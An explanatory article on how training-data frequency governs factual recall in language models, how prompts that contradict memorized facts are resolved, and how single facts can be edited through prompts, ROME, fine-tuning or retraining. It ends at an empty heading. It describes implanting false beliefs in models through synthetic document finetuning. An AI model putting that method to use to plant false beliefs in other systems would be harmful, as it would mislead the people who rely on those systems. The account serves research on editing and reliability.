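# How strongly learned associations govern what language models say, and whether single facts can be edited without retraining

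## How a language model arrives at an answer, and what it would mean to change one fact

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". After each run, the software picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend only on the text so far and the model's weights, which are billions of fixed numbers.

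During training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The model learns facts the same way it learns other patterns in text. After training on many passages where "Space Needle" appears near "Seattle", it gives "Seattle" a high probability after "The Space Needle is in downtown", much as it gives "York" a high probability after "New". A learned association is a link of this kind, acquired in training, that makes one word or idea more probable given another.

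Researchers usually write a factual association as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The order matters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that changing what a model outputs about the Space Needle does not change what it outputs when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both takes two edits.

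### From the prompt to "Seattle"

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and passes it through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Both add to it:

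vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written into it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. According to the survey, attention mainly moves information between positions, while MLP layers often retrieve facts.

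When a model reads the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vectors at "Needle" and "downtown" initially represent only those words. Neither contains information about a tower, and "Needle" could just as well come from a sentence about sewing. Attention heads then bring "Space" into the position of "Needle". Meng and colleagues propose that MLP layers in the middle of the network respond to the full name by adding information that training has linked to it, including the city, and that attention heads in higher layers copy this information to the last position, "downtown". A final step converts the vector there into a score for each vocabulary token, and "Seattle" gets the highest score. This account of where recall happens is a hypothesis based largely on causal tracing, a method that corrupts the subject of a prompt and looks for the internal states that, when restored, bring back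 the answer.

### Measuring the strength of an association

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 after this prompt and "Paris" 0.01, with the remaining 0.09 spread over other words. The odds are 90 to 1. Taking natural logarithms turns the odds into a difference, the margin:

margin = log P(Seattle) − log P(Paris) = log 0.90 − log 0.01 ≈ 4.5 nats

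Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A prompt or an edit must shift the margin by more than 4.5 nats to make "Paris" the likelier answer, and by 9 nats to give "Paris" the lead that "Seattle" had.

Plain probabilities would hide much of this. If further training raised "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.99 and cut "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability of "Seattle" would rise only slightly, but its odds against "Paris" would go from 90:1 to 9,900:1, a margin of 9.2 nats. The margin also suits the way a transformer works. For one-token answers, it equals the difference between the two final scores, which the model computes from a sum of contributions. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each attention head and each MLP layer therefore raises or lowers the margin by some number of nats. A prompt that places the Space Needle in Paris also contributes to this sum, through heads that copy "Paris"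 forward. Later layers respond to the output of earlier ones, so deleting a component can change the margin by more or less than its own contribution.

The measure is limited because it compares only two answers and varies with the wording of the prompt. When an answer has several tokens, their log-probabilities are added together, so a long name tends to score lower than a short one for reasons unrelated to the fact.

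The usual test of an edit, Meng and colleagues' main efficacy score, counts it as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, however small the margin. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured the size of that margin, as the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after edits by three methods. The margins averaged 14.40, 8.17 and 2.95 nats, which correspond to odds of roughly 1.8 million to 1, 3,500 to 1 and 19 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

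### Activation patching

The margin measures the strength of an association but doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. The standard tool for finding those parts is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input.

Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the model's internal states, then runs the second and gets "Rome". The experimenter then runs the second prompt again, replacing the state at one layer and token position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that single state was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between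 the two answers. If the output stays at "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. In practice, researchers repeat this for all layers and positions and for many pairs of prompts. A positive result identifies one route by which the model produces the answer, and there may be others.

### Four ways to change an answer

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), Meta's public description of a model with 70 billion weights, calls it a "static model" and gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. Until someone intervenes, the weights don't reflect later changes in the world, and they retain errors from the training text. There are four broad ways to intervene, and their costs differ enormously.

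The easiest way to change one fact is to state it in the prompt. The added sentence leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal states only for that run. The correction lasts as long as the sentence remains in the text the model processes. Each query uses a few extra tokens, and a search system is also needed if software has to find the right sentence first.

A second way is to overwrite selected weights. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix in one MLP layer. An edit to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, took about two seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU). The change applies to every later conversation but may not be permanent. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) documents edits that disappeared when the model was trained further for other purposes, and the lost edits tended to involve rarer words.

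Further training on new text, or fine-tuning, also changes the weights for every later conversation, but nobody chooses in advance which weights will hold the fact. The computation required depends on how thorough the training is. Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning baselines adjusted a single layer in at most 25 optimization steps. By contrast, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted one false fact in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 generated documents written as though the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document finetuning. Its main practical drawback, according to Sutradhar and Roger (2026) in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, is that every new set of facts needs a new training run.

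The last way is to retrain from the start, which replaces every weight. Meta reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens took 7.0 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a closely related chip. At that price, the run would have cost between $10 million and $21 million. Developing a model costs far more than its final run (they estimate about ten times as much in computing for OpenAI in 2024), but a developer who only wanted to correct the data could reuse a known training method. The Llama run used about ten billion times as much processor time as the two-second edit, though for a model 47 times larger and on different hardware.

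Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, rank retraining as the strongest guarantee but consider it infeasible at the scale of deployed systems. The guarantee also depends on the new training text. If thousands of pages still place the Space Needle in Seattle, a model trained on them will learn "Seattle" again.

### Saying the new fact, using it, and losing the old one

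Reports that an edit "worked" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the model outputs the new answer, "Paris", when given the edited prompt or a close paraphrase. Most standard scores measure this.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the fact. If the Space Needle were in Paris, directions to it, the language on its signs and the currency in its gift shop should all change. Slocum and colleagues tested this kind of use by implanting the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the work assumed. The field's terms don't clearly separate stating a fact from using it. Gu and colleagues use "generalization" to cover paraphrases of the edited question. *Towards Reliable,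 Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "generality" to include questions whose answers logically depend on the fact. A method could score well under the first definition and badly under the second.

An edited model can state a new fact but fail to use it when the task changes even slightly. Gu and colleagues gave their edited models a multiple-choice question that listed both the old and new answers. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time, and the three edited models chose it 79.4%, 41.9% and 37.3% of the time. The 41.9% figure belongs to the method with the 8.17-nat margin, which had favored the new answer by odds of thousands to one in free text.

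Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false fact in the prompt applied it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when given a second model's arguments against it. Sutradhar and Roger counted only responses that acted on a fact in the prompt without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was 0.09. The two results are compatible because a model can use a fact from the prompt while still citing the prompt as its source.

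The strongest claim about an edit is that it removed the old fact. A prompt cannot do this because it doesn't change the weights, and overwriting weights often fails to do it too. Baser and colleagues trained a short prefix, a string of artificial input vectors, to draw the original answers out of edited models without changing the models' weights. The prefix restored 80.07% of edited facts that were not used to train it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly concludes that edits made with ROME and a related method divert attention so that the original fact does not surface, but leave it encoded in the model.

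When later training erases an edit, the original fact does not necessarily return. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after later training the model answered "London".

### Two questions and the studies that bear on them

One question is how strongly learned associations govern a model's output, especially when the prompt contradicts them. Another is whether someone can change a single association by altering a few weights, without retraining the model. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, even when an intervention confirms that the mechanism matters.

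To study how strongly learned associations govern what a model says, some researchers count how often a fact occurs in the training data and compare the count with what the model recalls. This relates the strength of an association to repetition but does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Others write prompts that contradict the model's training and record which answer the model gives, or patch activations to find which components carry each answer. To study whether single facts can be edited without retraining, researchers change the model's weights directly. They then test whether the edited model reflects the new fact and its consequences and whether the edit damaged anything else, and compare the results with those of further training.

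## Evidence from training data: how repetition makes an association strong

Training reduces a penalty called cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.01 nats for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Over a large body of text, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

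To see why, suppose one context appears *m* + *n* times, followed *m* times by answer A and *n* times by answer B. If the model gives A a probability of *q* and B the remaining 1 − *q*, the total penalty is

−*m* log *q* − *n* log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when *m*/*q* = *n*/(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *m* / (*m* + *n*)

The margin of A over B is then log(*m*/*n*). Each doubling of the ratio adds only 0.69 nats, so a margin of 9 nats would need a ratio of about 8,000 to 1.

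### Two facts with almost the same wording

The calculation assumes that both answers follow exactly the same context. Different facts are usually worded differently, and a model can use these differences to give each context its own answer, but it may fail to detect them.

Suppose there were a miniature Space Needle in Denver, and the training text contained "The Space Needle is in Seattle" 100 times and "The miniature Space Needle is in Denver" once. A model that takes account of "miniature" can bring the penalty on both answers close to zero. If a model ignores the word, all 101 sentences give it the same context, and its penalty is lowest when it assigns "Seattle" a probability of 100/101, or 99.0%. When a user asks about the miniature, this model can wrongly answer "Seattle" even though every training sentence was true. It does so about 99% of the time if the software samples tokens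 in proportion to their probabilities, and every time if the software always picks the most likely token.

Missing "miniature" also adds an average of only 0.056 nats per sentence to the penalty, compared with 0.69 if the two facts were equally common. Most of the total (4.6 of 5.6 nats) comes from the Denver sentence, so each pass through the text offers only one good opportunity to correct the error. How often real models miss such words has to be measured by experiment.

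### Counting facts in real training text

The most direct way to look for a frequency effect is to count how often facts appear in a model's training data and compare the counts with what the model recalls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* for OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that contain both the fact's subject and its object. They then questioned copies of the model saved at different points in training.

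The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak at 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, had reached *r* = 0.95 by 30,000, and was 0.93 after 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. English accuracy rose to about 80% within 50,000 steps and barely improved after that.

The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well frequency predicts whether the model knows a particular fact. A single fact is either recalled or not, so the probabilities of recall behind the correlation describe groups of facts. The correlation also pools all 12 languages, and OLMo's training text is mostly English, so the rarer facts tend to be in languages the model handles less well. Liu and colleagues did find that recall rose with frequency within individual languages, but frequency predicted recall much less well in their test on single facts.

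For that test, they chose the frequency cut-off in each language that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The English cut-off, 108 documents, classified 82% of facts correctly, but OLMo recalled most English facts anyway. In a version of the test that left out facts with identical names in another language, the cut-off classified 751 of 914 English facts correctly, while labelling every fact "recalled" would have classified 747 correctly. In Arabic, the cut-off classified only one more fact correctly, out of 1,197, than labelling every fact "not recalled" would have. Although frequency closely tracked average recall, it was poor at predicting whether OLMo would recall a particular fact.

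Many of the exceptions were rare facts that the model got right. OLMo recalled 210 of the Arabic facts, and 209 of those fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English. They found that the model's internal vectors for these prompts were closer to those for the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. But many of the exceptions concerned continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right.

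How often a fact appears in training data also correlates with how a model represents it. For some relations, a single linear function converts the model's internal vector for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", into its vector for the object, "trumpet". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how reliably they could use such a function to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative. Across relations, this reliability correlated more closely with how often subjects and objects appeared together (*r* = 0.82) than with how often the subjects appeared at all (*r* = 0.66). Reliability was consistently high above an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences per fact in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training the model reached that number.

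Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, compared many more models by asking each of 38 for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Software then checked the references against bibliographic databases. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *N* + β log₁₀ *T* + γ)

where *N* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variance overall and 74% to 94% within individual model families. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as much literature on a topic went with a gain of about 0.08 in quality. The number of published works is only a stand-in for the training data, however, and a topic with millions of papers also gives the model more real papers to name.

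### Is it frequency, or are common facts easier?

A fact that appears in many documents is usually also famous. Writers state it in more ways, connect it to more related facts and perhaps explain it more clearly. Any of these could make the fact easier to learn, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of repetition just by counting how often the fact appears.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tried to rule out some of the alternatives. They started from the usual correlation. On trivia questions, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer, but in a sample of 300 that they read, only a third contained enough information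 to answer the question.

They then checked whether people also found questions about rare facts harder. Human accuracy was highest on those questions. But the people had the relevant passage in front of them, so the result is stronger evidence against bad wording as the reason models do poorly on these questions than against obscurity.

Kandpal and colleagues got better evidence by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. The relevant documents were therefore a cause of the higher accuracy. But deleting all of them doesn't show how much a tenfold difference in frequency changes accuracy, and the second model also trained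 for 30% fewer steps.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked at the wrong answers models give. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs. The correct answer in their dataset was Nokia, but "Bell Labs" appeared with "Google" in 5,167 training documents and with "Nokia" in only 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. This share was necessarily zero when the correct answer was the word that appeared most often with the subject, and it reached 95% for facts whose subject and answer appeared together least often. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because almost any wrong answer appears with the subject more often than a rare correct answer does.

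Kang and Choi also ranked possible answers only by how often each appeared with the subject, ignoring the relation. When the candidates were limited to answers that fit the relation, this ranking got about 60% of facts right, as many as GPT-J did. Much of the apparent factual knowledge on that test therefore required only co-occurrence counts.

None of these studies used prompts that contradict the training data, and *Memory vs. Context? (2026)* found that frequency affects reliance on memory differently in different models.

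### Overshadowing in controlled training

Researchers who write the training text themselves can set how often one fact appears relative to another and keep everything else the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* to study cases like the miniature Space Needle. They use "knowledge overshadowing" to mean that the common part of a prompt suppresses the part that should change the answer.

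Their cleanest test used sequences of random tokens, which removes any difference in fame or meaning. Each common sequence shared most of its tokens with a rare one but had a different ending. After training, they measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending to the common prompt. A score of 100% means that the distinguishing tokens made no difference. They also ran tests with invented facts in ordinary English, such as when or where an event happened. The results for two of the models were:

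| Model and training text | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, event locations | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, event times | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410M, random tokens | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Pythia-410M, event locations | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Pythia-410M, event times | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

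A model that always missed the distinguishing tokens, which should change the answer, would score 100% at every ratio. The rising scores therefore show that models make less use of these tokens as the imbalance grows, which the 99% calculation assumes. On random tokens at 100:1, all nine models scored between 88% and 100%, close to the worst case. The distinguishing words kept much more influence in ordinary English.

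Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned these results into three formulas for the same score, *R*:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

*R* = β log(*L*/*L*₀)

*R* = γ log(*S*/*S*₀)

*P* is relative popularity, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. *L* is relative length, the combined length of the shared and distinguishing parts divided by the length of the distinguishing part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens, and the distinguishing part is the single token "singer", so *L* is 7. *S* is the number of weights in the model. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. According to the formulas, doubling any of the three quantities raises the error rate by a fixed amount.

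To fit the lines, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences, changing one quantity at a time. They used popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, relative lengths from 1:1 to 100:1, and models with 160 million to 13 billion weights, including the Pythia, Mistral and Llama families. The training set was tiny (the paper gives both 1.96 million and 19.6 million tokens). They then used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, so for a true rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be about 46% or 54%.

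That is a good result for a simple formula, but it may not carry over to other tasks. In the 2024 tests, the same Pythia model at the same 100:1 ratio scored 92.4% on random tokens and 26.3% on event times, so frequency alone could not predict both scores. The English tasks also differ from the Space Needle case. In one published example of the location task, five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul". A model could fail by learning "Dubai" as the usual answer to such questions, without confusing two similar facts. Because the scores approach 100% at high ratios, the straight line for popularity must also flatten at some point.

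The formula for model size has the weakest support. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results on random tokens, the average score across Pythia models rose from 77.3% at 160 million weights to 78.4% at 1.4 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion, a small increase for a model more than 17 times larger. The models with 6 or 7 billion weights scored around 90%, but they came from other families, so size was not the only difference.

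Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, found that larger models made fewer factual errors when the dataset was held fixed. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion weights on fact triples, and each triple appeared once per pass through the data. The models needed 20 or more passes to approach their lowest error rates, and the largest still got about 5% of the triples wrong on the smallest dataset. This finding is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, because Hron and colleagues measured errors over a whole collection of facts, while Zhang and colleagues tested only rare facts with a common near-duplicate. A larger model could store more facts overall and still apply a dominant pattern too broadly when a rare fact has a common near-duplicate.

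### How models acquire facts during training

The frequency argument also describes a stage that models pass through while learning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, typically with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests used sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not pass by repeating a memorized sentence.

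At first, the models learned only how common each attribute value was in the whole population. They predicted much the same distribution of birthplaces for everyone, which is what minimizing cross-entropy produces when a model cannot yet tell people apart. Performance then stopped improving for a period roughly proportional to the number of people. The models began to connect individuals with their own attributes only after this plateau.

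During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by giving new models the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, although the rarest people then took longer to learn. Unequal frequency can therefore help a model develop the attention patterns it needs for recall while leaving it worse at recalling rare facts.

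After that, knowledge builds up gradually. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted new facts into the training of OLMo models. Each exposure raised the probability of the fact, but some of the gain then faded, so the model had to see the fact again before it lost the gain. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports results for models with 360 million weights trained on natural text with fictional facts mixed in. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Those facts had no prior fame, so the result supports a real effect of repetition. The numbers may differ in models hundreds of times larger.

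Repeating one sentence is also less useful than stating a fact in several ways. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights? (2026)* describes a 4-billion-weight model that learned to recite new facts from a repeated statement. Training it for 192 steps instead of 24 did not make it better at applying the facts or combining them with others. *Facts in Stats (2025)* cites earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had met it in several sentence templates. The number of documents that mention a fact therefore reflects both how often the model meets the fact and how many wordings it meets.

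### What new facts do to old ones

Learning new associations can damage existing ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a small network with no attention layers showed much the same damage. These results suggest that the new facts disrupted old ones in the MLP layers.

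New facts can also spill over into unrelated answers. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models (2024)* describes a model fine-tuned on the false statement that mammals arrived on Earth 79 million years ago. The model then used "79" when asked how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. Statements that conflicted with the model's existing knowledge caused more of this spillover than mundane facts or randomly jumbled ones. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it (2025)* reports that measurements taken before training can predict how much a new text will spill over.

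## Evidence from prompts that contradict what the model learned

Counting training documents shows how an association forms, but not what it takes to override one. Prompts that contradict the association test this by creating a context-memory conflict, in which the answer in the prompt differs from the memorized answer. The memorized answer is the one the model gives from its weights alone. These tests show which answer prevails for a particular wording, and sometimes by how much, but not how the network produces either answer.

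### Contradicting a capital city

In *Entity-based knowledge conflicts in question answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with a similar but false one. Later studies followed this approach. Wu, Wu and Zou write in *ClashEval* that the models in the 2021 study strongly favoured what they had learned in training.

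Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts in which a single sentence contradicted a fact the model had learned. A typical prompt stated that London is the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital in a question-and-answer format. The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion weights. They gave the memorized answer more often when the country, or the false capital, appeared more frequently in the training text.

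In September 2026, *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. The researchers paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 47,299 prompts, and added five other kinds of fact. The table gives the average rate of memorized answers across the 31 models and the rank correlation between that rate and model size.

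| Relation | Prompts | Memorized answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | 193 | 0.58 | +0.43 |
| World capital | 47,299 | 0.30 | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 0.22 | +0.80 |
| Book author | 500 | 0.18 | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 0.07 | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 0.07 | +0.81 |

The overall rate was 0.24. On a smaller set of 2,146 prompts, the models gave the prompt's answer about 71% of the time on average, and some of the remaining answers matched neither the prompt nor the memorized answer. One false sentence was therefore usually enough to override what the model had memorized.

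A low rate does not always mean that the prompt overrode an association, because a model cannot give a memorized answer it never learned. Without the false sentence, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the book authors correctly. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights correctly named 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so those two relations provide the fairest test of whether a prompt overrides an association. Models may do best on official languages because few answers are possible and the right one often resembles the country's name, as "Polish" resembles "Poland".

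Larger models gave memorized answers more often, partly because they knew more of the facts. The correlation between model size and memorized answers was 0.53 overall, but it was about 0.8 for the four relations that small models often didn't know and less than 0.5 for capitals and languages. The overall correlation therefore overstates how much reliance on memory grows with size.

### Stronger associations resist more, but not in every model

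In 17 of the 31 models, memorized answers were clearly more frequent for countries with more common names. Pythia-12B gave them for 10.9% of prompts about the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 74.5% of prompts about the tenth with the most common names. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the test, the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%.

*Memory vs. Context?* offers two explanations for the exceptions. First, the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for frequency to stop mattering. Second, the frequencies come from a general word list, which may not match the training text of any of these models. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorized answer to at most 2.4% of prompts in every group of countries, so the rate could hardly vary with frequency. That does not explain the base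 version, whose rates stayed between 21% and 32% without rising.

Wu and colleagues used a more direct measure of strength, the probability a model gave its own answer before it received a document. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answer in the accompanying document. Among the models whose probabilities they could read, when the probability of a model's own answer was 10 percentage points higher, the model adopted the document's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often.

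Even a model that was nearly certain of its own answer often gave the document's answer instead. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and that year's Claude Opus 31%. The models adopted extreme errors, such as a dose ten times too high, less often than slight ones.

Post-training can also change how often a model gives memorized answers. This stage follows the initial training on raw text and teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave memorized answers 12.7 points less often, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave them 20.9 points more often. For book authors, the rate fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 model of the same size. All the models received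 plain text, without the chat format that post-trained models normally use, and had to answer within ten tokens, so the figures may not apply to ordinary use, especially for reasoning models.

### How much depends on the wording

If a model's answer depended only on the strength of the learned association and of the evidence in the prompt, more evidence should make the prompt's answer more common, and irrelevant text should make no difference. The first expectation held. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated the false claim, the prompt's answer became more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. In the base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, it rose from 39% to 97%. Stating the false capital twice instead of once also raised the rate, to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

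Irrelevant text also had a large effect. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 39 percentage points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Text about plant cells is not evidence about Poland's capital, so the rate of memorized answers must reflect more than the relative strength of memory and evidence.

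Another test made the false sentence true by adding "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-12B then favoured the false capital over the real one in 9% of cases, down from 51%. Pythia-160M, the smallest model, favoured it in 97% of cases, against 96% without the "not". This suggests that Pythia-160M was mostly repeating a city that had just appeared, rather than following the prompt's meaning.

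The form of the question mattered most. Given the same false sentence each time, Qwen3-14B almost never favoured the memorized capital in the question-and-answer form (0.0%), but did so 71.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, which seems to come from a test on the Pythia models alone. The 95-point difference comes from the comparison of all 31 models in the body of the paper.

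The words "of course" may have changed the result without strengthening the association. They usually introduce something everyone knows, so the true capital may be the likelier continuation even after a sentence that contradicts it. The 0.24 average describes how these models behave with one form of question. It isn't a fixed property of the models, because another form can nearly reverse the result.

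### Redefining a familiar word

When a prompt contains a false sentence about Poland, it isn't entirely clear what the model should answer, since the sentence might be a mistake. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, avoided much of this doubt by giving familiar words temporary definitions. The design follows the Stroop test in psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" and are slower when the word and the ink colour don't match.

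In one example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the prompt asks for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. The prompt supports "forest", but the model learned in training to associate "doctor" with "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with "class" in both the glossary and the question. The two candidate answers stay the same, so a difference between the prompts in how strongly the model favors one answer over the other reflects the change of word.

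The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B favoured "forest" over "hospital" by 16.78 nats in the control and 8.03 nats in the conflict. The familiar meaning of "doctor" thus reduced the margin by 8.75 nats, lowering the odds of "forest" over "hospital" from about 19 million to 1 to about 3,000 to 1. The model still strongly favoured "forest", so a test that recorded only the top answer would have shown no effect.

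Wang tested 176 words in four kinds of prompt on 11 models with 1 billion to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo and Mistral families. Each model's average interference was between 1.31 and 2.71 nats, so the "doctor" example is an unusually strong case. Interference averaged 3.97 nats for arbitrary redefinitions, but only 1.16 nats for those that gave a word the meaning of its opposite, such as "small" for "big".

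Wang measured the strength of the familiar association by asking for a related word without any redefinition and recording the margin of "hospital" over "forest". After adjustment for word frequency, model size and other differences, each additional nat of this margin went with 0.114 nats more interference. The slope was between 0.15 and 0.20 for three of the four kinds of redefinition. For the fourth, opposites, it was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

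These slopes are small. If the definition only added a fixed number of nats to "forest", and the control word favoured neither answer, each nat by which "doctor" ordinarily favours "hospital" would add one nat of interference, giving a slope of 1. The measured slopes suggest that the definition cancels most of the association rather than just outweighing it, although errors in measuring the ordinary margin would also flatten the slopes.

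Wang also used activation patching to test what would restore the lost margin, but only for opposites and in five models with 1 billion to 2 billion weights. Copying internal states from the control run at three words (the redefined word, its new meaning and the word in the question) restored between 92% and 106% of the loss. When the state at the new meaning came from a different item, the average margin in each of the five models was worse than before patching. Both patches lowered the score of the familiar answer, but the mismatched one lowered the score of the prompted answer much more. Weakening the old association is therefore not enough to restore the margin if the new one weakens too. However, the mismatched state usually came from a different word, so the test cannot separate the effect of the link between word and definition from the effect of the new meaning's identity.

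### Do larger models rely more on memory?

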